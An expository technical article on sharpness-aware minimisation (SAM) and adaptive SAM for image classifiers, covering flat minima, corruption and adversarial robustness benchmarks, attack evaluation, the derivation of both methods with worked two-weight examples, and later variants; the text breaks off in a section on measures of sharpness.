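# Sharpness-aware minimisation and adaptive SAM as training methods for adversarial and corruption robustness

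## Three kinds of disturbance: to the weights, to the input by chance, and to the input by an attacker

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains a neural network by looking for weights, the network's internal numbers, at which the error on the training data stays low even if the weights move a small distance in the worst direction. Adaptive SAM (ASAM) does the same but lets each weight move in proportion to its size. Both methods came out of work on generalisation, meaning accuracy on data outside the training set. Researchers have since tried using them to make image classifiers stay accurate when a picture is noisy, blurred or deliberately manipulated. It isn't obvious that this should work, because SAM disturbs only the weights during training, whereas the disturbances after training are to the pictures.

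### Classifiers, training and flat minima

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture, $x$, and computes a score $z_k$ for each of $K$ classes; the class with the highest score is its answer. The weights $w$ are the multipliers inside that computation, and the networks in this literature have millions of them. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, usually the cross-entropy. The scores first become probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the loss on a picture whose correct class is $y$ is

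$$L(w;x,y) = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}.$$

A probability of 0.9 on the correct class gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. To lower the average loss, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) draws a random batch of training pictures, computes the gradient (the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest), moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction, and repeats this many thousands of times.

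Large networks can fit their training pictures almost perfectly and still make mistakes on new ones. The generalisation gap is the accuracy on training data minus the accuracy on test data, so a network with 100% training accuracy and 95% test accuracy has a gap of 5 points. Most experiments on SAM and robustness use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour pictures, 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as frog, ship and truck. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of pictures of the same size, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger photographs.

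Many weight settings fit a training set about equally well, so training error can't show which will do best on new images. In *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (1994), Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed also looking at the error at nearby weights. They defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays small and roughly constant. At a sharp minimum, even small changes to the weights raise the error.

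They prefer flat minima because these take fewer bits to write down. The weights at a sharp minimum need many decimal places, because rounding them ruins the fit, while many of the weights at a flat minimum need only a few. The principle of minimum description length favours the shortest description that still accounts for the data, because a short description has little room for memorising chance details of the training set. The longer paper, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's *Flat Minima* (1997), turns this into an algorithm. It uses the largest possible box around the current weights within which the network's outputs barely change. The negative logarithm of the box's volume measures the number of bits that the weights need, and training minimises that quantity together with the ordinary error.

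In one of their tests, a small network had to learn a two-class problem from 200 noisy points, where the lowest possible error rate was 9.27%. Ten networks with ordinary training ended 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that rate, while ten trained with the flat-minimum search ended 0.00 to 0.25 points above it. The result is clear, but this is a toy problem, and the description-length argument is more a motivation than a proof. The argument also has a known weakness. Dinh and colleagues showed in 2017 that rescaling a network's layers can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp by the usual measures without changing the function the network computes, as *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) recounts. ASAM is partly a response to that problem.

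### What moves, and who chooses the movement

Let $v$ be a change to the weights and $\delta$ a change to the picture. SAM and ASAM disturb the weights only during training, when they leave the picture as it is and choose a $v$ that raises the loss $L(w+v;x,y)$. The finished classifier runs with undisturbed weights, so robustness tests don't disturb them either. Disturbing the weights in training therefore improves robustness only if the benefit carries over to disturbed pictures.

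Pictures go wrong in two very different ways. A camera shakes, fog comes down, or software compresses a file too hard. In these cases the change takes no account of the classifier. An attacker, by contrast, studies the classifier and picks the $\delta$ that will fool it. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, describe this as the difference between average-case and worst-case performance. If $f(x)$ is the classifier's answer and $C$ a collection of corruptions, corruption robustness is

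$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\Pr\nolimits_{(x,y)}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\big],$$

an average over corruptions that someone fixed beforehand. Adversarial robustness replaces the average with the most damaging change available.

Good results on corrupted pictures are weak evidence that a classifier will withstand attacks. A CIFAR picture consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), and a random change to all of them will rarely line up with the particular combination that flips the classifier's answer, whereas an attacker searches for that combination. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites earlier proofs that a network can withstand random noise and remain vulnerable to attack.

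### Corruption accuracy

To build ImageNet-C, the usual test for chance disturbances, Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's validation pictures:

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

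ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption at five severities each, which makes 75 corrupted versions of the ImageNet validation set. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same scheme to the smaller CIFAR images. The networks under test should not have been trained on these corruptions, because the benchmarks are meant to measure how well they classify images with unfamiliar corruptions.

Corruption accuracy is the share of corrupted pictures that a network classifies correctly, averaged over kinds and severities of corruption. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopts this definition for its public leaderboard of robust classifiers. Hendrycks and Dietterich themselves report a "mean corruption error", which divides a network's error on each corruption by the error of AlexNet, an older network, so that hard corruptions such as fog do not dominate the average.

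Both numbers depend on clean accuracy as well as robustness. A classifier that improves on clean images will usually improve on corrupted ones too, even if it loses as many points to corruption as before. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that, from AlexNet to the later ResNet-50, error on clean ImageNet images fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and mean corruption error fell from 100 to 76.7, but the accuracy the networks lost to corruption hardly changed. SAM raises clean accuracy, so a gain in its corruption accuracy needs to be compared with the gain on clean images.

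Papers also differ in how much of the benchmark they use, so it is safer to compare results within a paper than between papers. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024), for instance, averages over nine kinds of corruption at the middle severity, on 1,000 randomly selected examples.

### Attack budgets and robust accuracy

An attacker with no limits could replace the frog with a ship, so a meaningful test caps the size of $\delta$. This cap is the attack budget, $\epsilon$, and it depends on which norm measures the size. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the usual budgets for CIFAR-10 are $\epsilon = 8/255$ in $\ell_\infty$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$ in $\ell_2$.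 For ImageNet, the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget is $4/255$.

In the usual 256-level encoding, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every colour value by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range. An $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR picture, shifts each value by about 2.3 levels, though the attacker may concentrate the change on a few pixels instead. Robustness figures mean little without their budget, and work on SAM often uses much smaller budgets than usual. Zhang and colleagues, for example, mostly used 1/255 in $\ell_\infty$ and 32/255 (about 0.125) in $\ell_2$.

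Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier gets right under every change within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)=y\}\Big].$$

A picture that the classifier already gets wrong without any attack counts as a failure. The attack success rate leaves those pictures out. It is the share of correctly classified pictures that an attack turns into errors, so that

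$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy}\times(1-\text{attack success rate}),$$

where clean accuracy means accuracy on unaltered test pictures. A training method that only lifts clean accuracy raises the robust accuracy a little and leaves the success rate where it was, which makes the success rate the better guide to whether a classifier has become harder to fool.

### Attacks, and why weak ones mislead

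The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step. It computes how the loss changes with each pixel value and moves every value by the full budget in the harmful direction, $x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(w;x,y))$. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind and, after each, pulls the picture back inside the budget:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(w;x^t,y))\big),$$

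where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ the pulling back. AutoAttack runs four different attacks one after another and counts a picture as lost if any of them succeeds.

A network's measured robustness depends on the strength of the attack. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested one CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 8/255. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean pictures, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Of the pictures the network classified correctly without an attack, FGSM caused it to misclassify roughly 36% and twenty-step PGD roughly 48%.

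As Croce and colleagues explain in *RobustBench*, an attack can only give an upper bound on robust accuracy. If it finds a harmful change, the picture is vulnerable, but if it finds none, either none exists or the search may have been poor. Computing the exact answer is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so researchers rely on searching well.

A search for adversarial examples can fail badly. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack and used it to retest 49 published classifiers. All but one were less robust than their papers had reported, 13 of them by more than 10 percentage points. One classifier's robust accuracy fell from the reported 31.4% to zero. An improved form of PGD left that classifier correct on 89.48% of the images when it used cross-entropy as its loss, but on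 none when it used a different loss.

When the classifier puts a probability of almost 1 on the correct class, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the image is almost zero, and a computer's finite precision can round it to exactly zero. The attack then has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the scores $z_k$ by a large constant produces this effect without changing the classifier's predictions. AutoAttack avoids this problem by including a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores, an attack that searches for the smallest change that causes an error, and a random search that needs no gradients. If a training method such as SAM alters a classifier's confidence, the classifier's score under FGSM or PGD may therefore change even though its real vulnerability has not.

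*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the most reliable benchmark in common use, and still uses a perturbation budget of 8/255.

### Adversarial training and its price

The best-established defence is to attack the classifier while it learns. Mądry and colleagues formulated adversarial training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_w\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L(w;x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

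For each batch, PGD approximates the inner maximum by searching for the version of each image with the highest loss, and SGD then takes a step towards the outer minimum by updating the weights on those versions instead of the originals. SAM also has a min-max form, but its inner maximum is over the weights. Danskin's theorem says that an adversarial training update lowers the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for real networks, but the loss still fell steadily in the experiments. The inner attack has to be strong. Networks trained against FGSM with a large perturbation budget learned to handle the narrow range of changes FGSM makes, but had no resistance to PGD.

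Each step of the inner attack takes about as much computation as a normal training step, since it also needs a forward and a backward pass. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) say that a training iteration with the usual ten-step attack takes nine times the computation of a regular one; Zhang and colleagues say ten times. High robust accuracy takes much more computation than that. The best network of Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, after training on 300 million synthetic images. They also ran a small study with human volunteers and estimated that about 10% of the attacked images no longer fit their original label, so a perfect score at this perturbation size is probably not a sensible target.

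Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy. The network that scored 87.3% for Mądry and colleagues reaches 95.2% with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust classifiers from RobustBench with ordinary classifiers of the same or a closely related design. On CIFAR-10, the robust classifiers were on average 7.59 points less accurate on clean pictures in the $\ell_\infty$ category and 3.50 points less accurate in the $\ell_2$ category. The losses were slightly larger, 7.92 and 4.04 points, when only classifiers of exactly the same design were compared. Even the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier in the $\ell_\infty$ category, with 75.28% robust accuracy, lost some clean accuracy, scoring 93.6%.

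Adversarial training may not be worthwhile for a classifier that mostly handles images no attacker has altered, because it lowers accuracy on those images by several percentage points. Zhang and colleagues propose SAM for this case, as a substitute that needs less computation and leaves clean accuracy intact but gives less protection against attacks.

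## How SAM and ASAM choose the weight disturbance

SAM chooses its weight disturbance with a one-line formula instead of the many-step inner search used in adversarial training, so each update needs only one extra pass through the network.

### SAM's objective and the one-step solution

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, introduced SAM as the problem

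$$\min_w\;\Big[\max_{\|v\|_2\le\rho}L_S(w+v)\Big]+\lambda\|w\|_2^2,$$

where $L_S$ is the average loss on the training set $S$, $v$ is the disturbance and $\rho$ is the radius, the largest distance the weights may move. The last term is weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. (The paper writes $\epsilon$ for the disturbance, which here stands for the attack budget.) Subtracting $L_S(w)$ from the maximum gives the sharpness at $w$, so the bracket is the ordinary loss plus the sharpness.

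Finding that maximum exactly is out of reach for a network with millions of weights. Foret and colleagues instead treat the loss near $w$ as a straight slope. With $g=\nabla L(w)$,

$$L(w+v)\approx L(w)+v^\top g .$$

For a fixed length of $v$, the product $v^\top g$ is largest when $v$ points the same way as $g$. The best disturbance therefore uses the whole radius in that direction:

$$\hat v=\rho\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2},$$

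and the predicted rise in the loss is $\rho\|g\|_2$. One SAM update then goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of training pictures and compute its gradient $g$ at the current weights.
2. Move the weights to $w+\hat v$.
3. Compute the gradient of the same batch again, at the disturbed weights.
4. Go back to $w$ and take an ordinary step with the second gradient, $w\leftarrow w-\gamma\,\nabla L(w+\hat v)$, where $\gamma$ is the learning rate.

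$\hat v$ also changes when $w$ changes, so the exact gradient has a further term, which involves second derivatives of the loss. Foret and colleagues drop it. This makes little difference for most of training, because $\hat v$ has a fixed length and a small change in $w$ can therefore only move it at right angles to $g$. Such a movement matters only if the gradient at the disturbed point has a different direction from $g$. In their test on CIFAR-10, the updates with and without the term pointed in nearly the same direction during the first half of training and diverged near the end. The network trained without the term had the lower test error, which they could not explain.

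Computing the gradient twice roughly doubles the compute per step. To keep the comparison fair, Foret and colleagues also trained with ordinary SGD for twice as many epochs (passes through the training set) and reported the better of the two SGD scores. A WideResNet-28-10, a common large network for CIFAR, still had lower error rates with SAM than with SGD: 2.7% against 3.5% on CIFAR-10, and 16.5% against 18.8% on CIFAR-100.

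Searching more thoroughly for the worst-case disturbance barely improved SAM's test error. The search replaced SAM's single step with up to five steps of projected gradient ascent, as in a PGD attack but on the weights. At the end of training on CIFAR-10, the estimated rise in training error was 0.17 points with one step and 2.26 with five, so one step probably misses most of the available rise. Test error was 2.77% in both cases. On CIFAR-100, the extra steps lowered it only from 16.72% to 16.60%. The direction of the disturbance does matter, since random disturbances of the same length gave lower test accuracy.

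### The bound behind the objective

Foret and colleagues motivate the objective with a bound on the loss $L_D$ on new data. For $n$ training pictures and $k$ weights, with probability at least $1-q$ over the choice of training set,

$$L_D(w)\le\max_{\|v\|_2\le\rho}L_S(w+v)+\sqrt{\frac{k\log\!\Big(1+\frac{\|w\|_2^2}{\rho^2}\big(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{\log n}{k}}\big)^2\Big)+4\log\frac{n}{q}+\tilde O(1)}{n-1}} ,$$

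where $\tilde O(1)$ hides slowly growing terms. The proof assumes that adding random Gaussian noise to the weights does not, on average, lower the loss on new data. Foret and colleagues expect this to hold at the end of training but not for arbitrary weights.

A larger radius raises the first term and lowers the second, so the bound expresses a trade-off, but it is far too loose to be informative for actual networks. According to the proof, the right-hand side exceeds 1, making the bound trivial, whenever $\|w\|_2^2>\rho^2(e^{4n/k}-1)$. With 10 million weights and CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, this happens when $\|w\|_2$ exceeds about $0.14\rho$. At $\rho=0.05$, the typical weight would have to be at most about two millionths in magnitude for the bound to exclude anything.

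The proof also gives no particular reason to choose the worst disturbance, because it bounds the average loss under random noise and then replaces that average with the larger maximum. The bound would therefore support training with random disturbances at least as well, yet those did worse in the experiment. Foret and colleagues keep the form of the bound, but replace the square root with ordinary weight decay and choose $\rho$ by trial. SAM's results support it much more strongly than this theorem does.

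### Computing the disturbance on fewer pictures

The objective has one disturbance for the whole training set, but the algorithm computes a new one for each batch. With several processors it goes further. Each processor takes its share of the batch, say $m$ pictures, works out its own disturbance and its own second gradient, and the update averages those gradients. The method, often called m-SAM, then has the objective

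$$\min_w\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\;\max_{\|v\|_2\le\rho}\;\frac1m\sum_{i\in B_j}L(w+v;x_i,y_i),$$

where $B_1,\dots,B_N$ are groups of $m$ pictures. Subtracting the undisturbed loss from it leaves the *m-sharpness*. One disturbance shared by everyone can never do more damage than separate disturbances fitted to each group, so the objective becomes stricter as $m$ falls.

When Foret and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with different values of $m$, smaller values tended to give lower test error. The m-sharpness also predicted the generalisation gap better as $m$ fell, and better than the sharpness over the full training set, which is the quantity in their bound. This makes $m$ a hidden setting in SAM experiments, because it depends on how each batch is split across processors. Foret and colleagues split CIFAR batches of 256 over eight processors, giving $m=32$. Running the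 published algorithm with the same batch on a single processor gives $m=256$, which is a milder method at the same $\rho$. Using a small $m$ on one processor is possible but slow, because the disturbances have to be computed one after another, as *Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise* (2025) points out.

It is still uncertain why small groups help. In *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2022), Andriushchenko and Flammarion stress that SAM uses the same batch for both the disturbance and the update. According to *Implicit Regularization of Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Scale-Invariant Problems* (2024), they also showed that m-sharpness favours sparser solutions, but only in a simplified linear network with a quadratic loss.

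The most direct evidence comes from Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Friendly Sharpness-Aware Minimization*. A batch's gradient is the gradient of the full training set plus noise particular to that batch. They computed the disturbance on one random batch and the update on another, and concluded that the noise from the update's own batch is crucial to SAM's benefit. Disturbing the weights along that noise alone, without the full-gradient part, restored and even increased the benefit. This result fits the finding about small groups, whose gradients are noisier, but fits poorly with the view that SAM searches for the worst point on the loss surface of the whole training set. *Unveiling m-Sharpness* reaches a similar view mathematically by deriving an implicit penalty on sharpness from the gradient noise, though for a variant of SAM that doesn't divide by $\|g\|$.

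### The rescaling objection

SAM's radius is an ordinary distance, and distances between weights are partly arbitrary. Most of these networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying all the weights leading into a ReLU unit by a positive number $a$ multiplies its output by $a$, and dividing the weights leading out of it by $a$ cancels the change. Applying the map $(w_1,w_2)\mapsto(aw_1,\,w_2/a)$ to two successive layers therefore leaves the network's outputs unchanged but alters the sharpness. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues based their objection on this in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017).

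Two weights are enough to see it. Take

$$L(w_1,w_2)=\tfrac12(w_1w_2-1)^2,$$

the loss of a tiny two-layer network that should multiply its input by 1. The points $(1,1)$ and $(10,0.1)$ are both perfect minima and compute the same function. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, measures the curvature of the loss, and at any minimum of this example it is

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}w_2^2&1\\1&w_1^2\end{pmatrix},$$

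with largest eigenvalue $w_1^2+w_2^2$. This top curvature is 2 at $(1,1)$ and 100.01 at $(10,0.1)$. The sharpness in SAM's sense differs just as plainly. With $\rho=0.1$, the worst disturbance raises the loss by 0.011 at the first point and by 0.50 at the second, because a movement of 0.1 is tiny for a weight of 10 and doubles a weight of 0.1.

Measuring each weight's movement as a fraction of that weight's size removes the difference between the two minima. If $T=\mathrm{diag}(|w_1|,|w_2|)$, the curvature in these relative units is $THT$. All four entries of this matrix equal 1 at both minima, so the top curvature is 2 at both. A relative disturbance of size 0.1 raises the loss by 0.011 at either minimum.

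It is less clear how much this harms SAM in practice. The top curvature in this example happens to equal $\|w\|_2^2$, so ordinary weight decay already pulls training away from $(10,0.1)$ and towards $(1,1)$. Training may seldom reach such lopsided minima. But the objection shows that we can't judge how well a network generalises from its raw sharpness alone.

### ASAM's relative disturbance

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, build the relative measurement into training. They define adaptive sharpness as

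$$\max_{\|T_w^{-1}v\|_2\le\rho}L_S(w+v)-L_S(w),$$

where $T_w$, which they call a normalisation operator, is a diagonal matrix that holds the scale of each weight. The region of allowed disturbances is now an ellipsoid, long in the directions of large weights and short in those of small ones.

For rescaling not to change the measure, $T_w$ must satisfy $T_{Aw}^{-1}A=T_w^{-1}$ for every rescaling $A$ that leaves the loss unchanged. For example, if $A$ makes a weight ten times larger, its allowed movement must also grow tenfold. Any disturbance of the rescaled network $Aw$ has the form $Av$, and $L(Aw+Av)=L(w+v)$. The condition on $T_w$ means that $Av$ is allowed at $Aw$ exactly when $v$ is allowed at $w$, so both maxima are taken over the same set of losses.

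Kwon and colleagues offer two versions of $T_w$:

- The element-wise version uses each weight's own size, $T_w=\mathrm{diag}(|w_1|,\dots,|w_k|)$.
- The filter-wise version gives every weight in a convolutional filter the same scale, the Euclidean length of that filter. (A filter is a small group of weights that the network slides across the picture.) Weights outside filters keep their own sizes.

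Only the element-wise version cancels the rescaling of individual units, although the ASAM paper presents the filter-wise version as doing so too. The filter-wise version cancels a rescaling only when it multiplies each filter as a whole, whereas rescaling a single unit also divides one slice of every filter in the next layer. Similarly, *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) notes that several supposedly scale-invariant measures are unaffected by rescaling whole layers but change when single neurons are rescaled. Dinh and colleagues' argument also extends to more general changes of parameters, which neither version addresses.

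The two versions gave similar accuracy in the experiments. Kwon and colleagues adopted the element-wise version, which was slightly more accurate at $\rho=1$. They did not scale bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its outputs, because doing so brought no gain.

The formula for the disturbance follows from SAM's by a change of variable. Write $v=T_wu$, so that the constraint becomes $\|u\|_2\le\rho$. To first order,

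$$L(w+T_wu)\approx L(w)+u^\top T_wg .$$

This is SAM's problem again with $T_wg$ in place of $g$, so the best choice is $u=\rho\,T_wg/\|T_wg\|_2$. Converting back to $v$ gives

$$\hat v=\rho\,\frac{T_w^2\,g}{\|T_wg\|_2}.$$

One factor of $T_w$ comes from taking the gradient in relative units, and the other from converting the disturbance back to the original units. The rest of the update is the same as SAM's, including the two gradient computations.

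In practice, Kwon and colleagues replace $T_w$ with $T_w+\eta I$, where $\eta=0.01$, for numerical stability. Without the constant, a weight of zero could not be disturbed. The constant raises the scale for a weight of 0.5 only to 0.51, but it raises the scale for a weight of 0.001 elevenfold, to 0.011. For weights well below 0.01, the scales are nearly equal and ASAM treats them much as SAM would, so the published algorithm is only approximately scale-invariant. ASAM's generalisation bound also differs from SAM's, with $\eta\rho$ in place of $\rho$ in the penalty on the weights. At their CIFAR-10 setting, $\eta\rho$ is 0.005, a tenth of SAM's default radius, which makes the penalty even larger than in SAM's bound.

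### One step of each on the same loss

Take the two-weight loss again, start from $w=(2,\,0.25)$ and set $\rho=0.1$, leaving out ASAM's stability constant. The product of the weights is 0.5, the loss is 0.125 and the gradient is

$$g=(w_1w_2-1)\,(w_2,\,w_1)=(-0.125,\,-1).$$

SAM divides this by its length, 1.008, and multiplies by 0.1. ASAM needs $T_wg=(-0.25,-0.25)$, with length 0.354, and $T_w^2g=(-0.5,-0.0625)$.

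| | SAM | ASAM |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance $\hat v$ | (−0.012, −0.099) | (−0.141, −0.018) |
| Change relative to each weight | 0.6% and 40% | 7.1% and 7.1% |
| Length of $\hat v$ | 0.100 | 0.143 |
| Loss at the disturbed weights | 0.245 | 0.161 |
| Gradient at the disturbed weights | (−0.106, −1.392) | (−0.132, −1.056) |
| Weights after the update, $\gamma=0.1$ | (2.011, 0.389) | (2.013, 0.356) |

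SAM puts almost all of the disturbance on the small weight, where the slope is steepest. ASAM shrinks both weights by the same fraction. ASAM's disturbance is 43% longer than SAM's in ordinary distance, but it raises the loss much less.

Rescaling the starting weights to $(1,\,0.5)$ leaves the function unchanged, but SAM's disturbance now moves them by 4.5% and 18% respectively. ASAM's disturbance still moves both by 7.1%.

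Kwon and colleagues use a similar example, $L(w)=|w_1\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2)-0.04|$, to show the effect over many steps. SAM drifts along the valley of minima towards $(0.2,0.2)$, where the two weights are equal and the ordinary sharpness is lowest. ASAM settles close to where it entered the valley, because adaptive sharpness is the same along the whole valley. From the more unequal starting point $(0.3,0.033)$, SAM with $\rho=0.05$ never settles in the valley, whereas ASAM converges for any $\rho$ below $\sqrt2$. A suitable radius for SAM depends on how large the weights are during training.

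### Equal radii are not equal disturbances

SAM's disturbance always has length $\rho$. ASAM's length varies with the weights. Since $\hat v=T_wu$ and $\|u\|_2=\rho$, the element-wise version obeys

$$\|\hat v\|_2=\|T_wu\|_2\le\rho\,\max_i|w_i| .$$

The stability constant adds at most $\eta\rho$ to this. In the worked step the ceiling was $0.1\times2=0.2$ and the actual length 0.143. More exactly,

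$$\frac{\|\hat v\|_2}{\rho}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i w_i^2\,(w_ig_i)^2}{\sum_i(w_ig_i)^2}},$$

which is an average size of the weights, with more influence for those that are large and have steep slopes. In a network whose largest weight is 0.5, an ASAM step at $\rho=0.1$ is at most about 0.05 long, half of SAM's, and usually shorter because most weights are smaller than the largest. The filter-wise version has a higher ceiling, since a filter's length exceeds the size of any single weight in it.

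Running both methods at the same $\rho$ therefore usually means running ASAM at a much weaker setting, a point that bears directly on comparisons of their robustness. The radii in the original papers reflect this:

| Data | SAM (Foret and colleagues) | ASAM (Kwon and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 for most networks, 0.02 for one | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.05 to 0.2, depending on the network | 1.0 |
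| ImageNet | 0.05 | 1.0 |

Foret and colleagues call a radius of 0.05 a solid default for SAM. Kwon and colleagues ran SAM at 0.05 on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on CIFAR-100, and typically made ASAM's radius ten times as large. Their one exception on CIFAR-10 was a very deep PyramidNet, for which they set ASAM's radius to 1.0. ASAM's radius was twenty times SAM's on ImageNet, but only twice SAM's for a translation model, where they chose 0.2 for ASAM and 0.1 for SAM after a search.

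All these values come from searches for the best accuracy on unaltered data, so there is no reason to expect the same radius to be best against corruption or attack.

### Two criticisms of the one-step disturbance from 2026

SAM uses one gradient to disturb the weights, computes a second at the disturbed weights, and applies the second to the original weights. Chen and Zhou (2026) say in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* that the usual explanation, that this lowers the loss at the worst nearby point, does not account for applying the second gradient at a different point. They argue that, from the original weights, the second gradient points closer to the highest nearby loss than the first does, so stepping the opposite way moves the weights away from that region. They prove a version of this for a loss that curves upwards in every direction, at distances large enough for curvature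 to outweigh slope. Real loss surfaces may not meet these conditions, so they also plot the loss during training. The plots show the same tendency, but with a good deal of inaccuracy.

They also suggest why extra steps help so little. After several steps the path has curved, so the final gradient may point in an unhelpful direction when applied at the starting weights. SAM's accuracy on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18 was 80.93% with one step and 80.65% with four.

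Their alternative, XSAM, searches for the update direction instead of assuming it. It evaluates the loss at a set distance $\rho_m$ along 20 to 40 directions in the plane that contains the direction to the disturbed point and the gradient there. The update then moves the weights away from the direction with the highest loss. The best angle changes slowly, so one search per epoch is enough, and XSAM adds at most about 2.5% to SAM's computation.

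The gains in accuracy are small. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 reached 80.93% with SAM, 81.11% with ASAM and 81.24% with XSAM. On the DenseNet-121, Chen and Zhou report 83.99% for ASAM and 83.96% for XSAM, a difference well within the noise, although they describe XSAM as the most accurate method on both networks. Combining ASAM and XSAM gave the best results, 81.68% on the ResNet-18 and 84.06% on the DenseNet-121. This makes sense because ASAM changes the shape of the search region and XSAM changes the direction of the update.

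The complaint in Wang, Liu and colleagues' *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius* (2026) concerns the size of the disturbance. Expanding the loss at SAM's disturbed point gives

$$L(w+\hat v)\approx L(w)+\rho\|g\|_2+\tfrac12\hat v^\top H\hat v .$$

Flatness is about the last term, the curvature. For most of training the middle term is much larger, so SAM mainly penalises steep slopes, and curvature counts only late on, when the gradient is small. Their method, LE-SAM, fixes the predicted rise in the loss at a budget $\sigma$ and works out the radius from it at every step:

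$$\rho_t=\frac{\sigma}{\|g\|_2+\varrho},$$

with $\varrho$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Where the slope is steep the disturbance shrinks, and where it is gentle the disturbance grows. Because the radius could become enormous near a minimum, the full algorithm can cap it and reduce $\sigma$ to zero towards the end of training.

LE-SAM still penalises steep slopes, but on a logarithmic scale, which makes the penalty relatively stronger where slopes are gentle. Like SAM, it holds the disturbance fixed while it computes the second gradient, so the update is roughly $g+H\hat v$. This is the gradient of $L+\rho\|g\|_2$ for SAM and of $L+\sigma\log\|g\|_2$ for LE-SAM. Wang and colleagues therefore overstate the change when they argue that the middle term is now the constant $\sigma$, which leaves only curvature for training to reduce.

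The change seems to matter in practice. Switching from SGD to SAM for the last 40 of 200 epochs gave nearly the same accuracy as using SAM throughout. The same late switch to LE-SAM, without its cap and shrinking budget, gave much lower accuracy than a full run. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, Wang and colleagues report accuracies of 80.17% for SAM, 80.68% for ASAM and 81.51% for LE-SAM. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, they report 76.70% for SAM, 76.68% for ASAM and 77.41% for LE-SAM. LE-SAM took 1 to 3% longer per epoch than SAM. However, it keeps SAM's direction, so in the two-weight example its disturbance would still fall almost entirely on the small weight.

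## Whether SAM and ASAM lower sharpness, and whether that explains the smaller generalisation gap

Foret and colleagues designed SAM to find flat minima, and networks trained with it usually have a smaller generalisation gap. Flatness explains the smaller gap only if SAM lowers sharpness in practice and the lower sharpness causes the gap to narrow. Researchers dispute both points, partly because they use "sharpness" for different quantities.

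### Six measures of sharpness

| Measure | What it records | Does rescaling the layers change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case sharpness | Largest rise in the loss within a distance $\rho$ | Yes |
| Average-case sharpness | Mean change in the loss over random movements | Yes |
| Top Hessian eigenvalue | Curvature in the most curved direction | Yes |
| Adaptive sharpness | Largest rise when each weight's movement is proportional to its size | No |
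| Fisher–Rao norm | How strongly the loss responds when all weights grow by the same percentage | No, for ReLU networks |
| Relative flatness | Curvature in one layer, multiplied by the size of that layer's weights | No |

The first three are closely related. At a minimum the slope is zero, so a small movement $v$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac12 v^\top Hv$, where $H$ is the Hessian. If $\lambda_1$ is its largest eigenvalue and $k$ the number of weights, then for movements of length $\rho$

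$$\text{worst case}\approx\tfrac12\rho^2\lambda_1,\qquad \text{average case}\approx\tfrac12\rho^2\,\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(H)}{k}.$$
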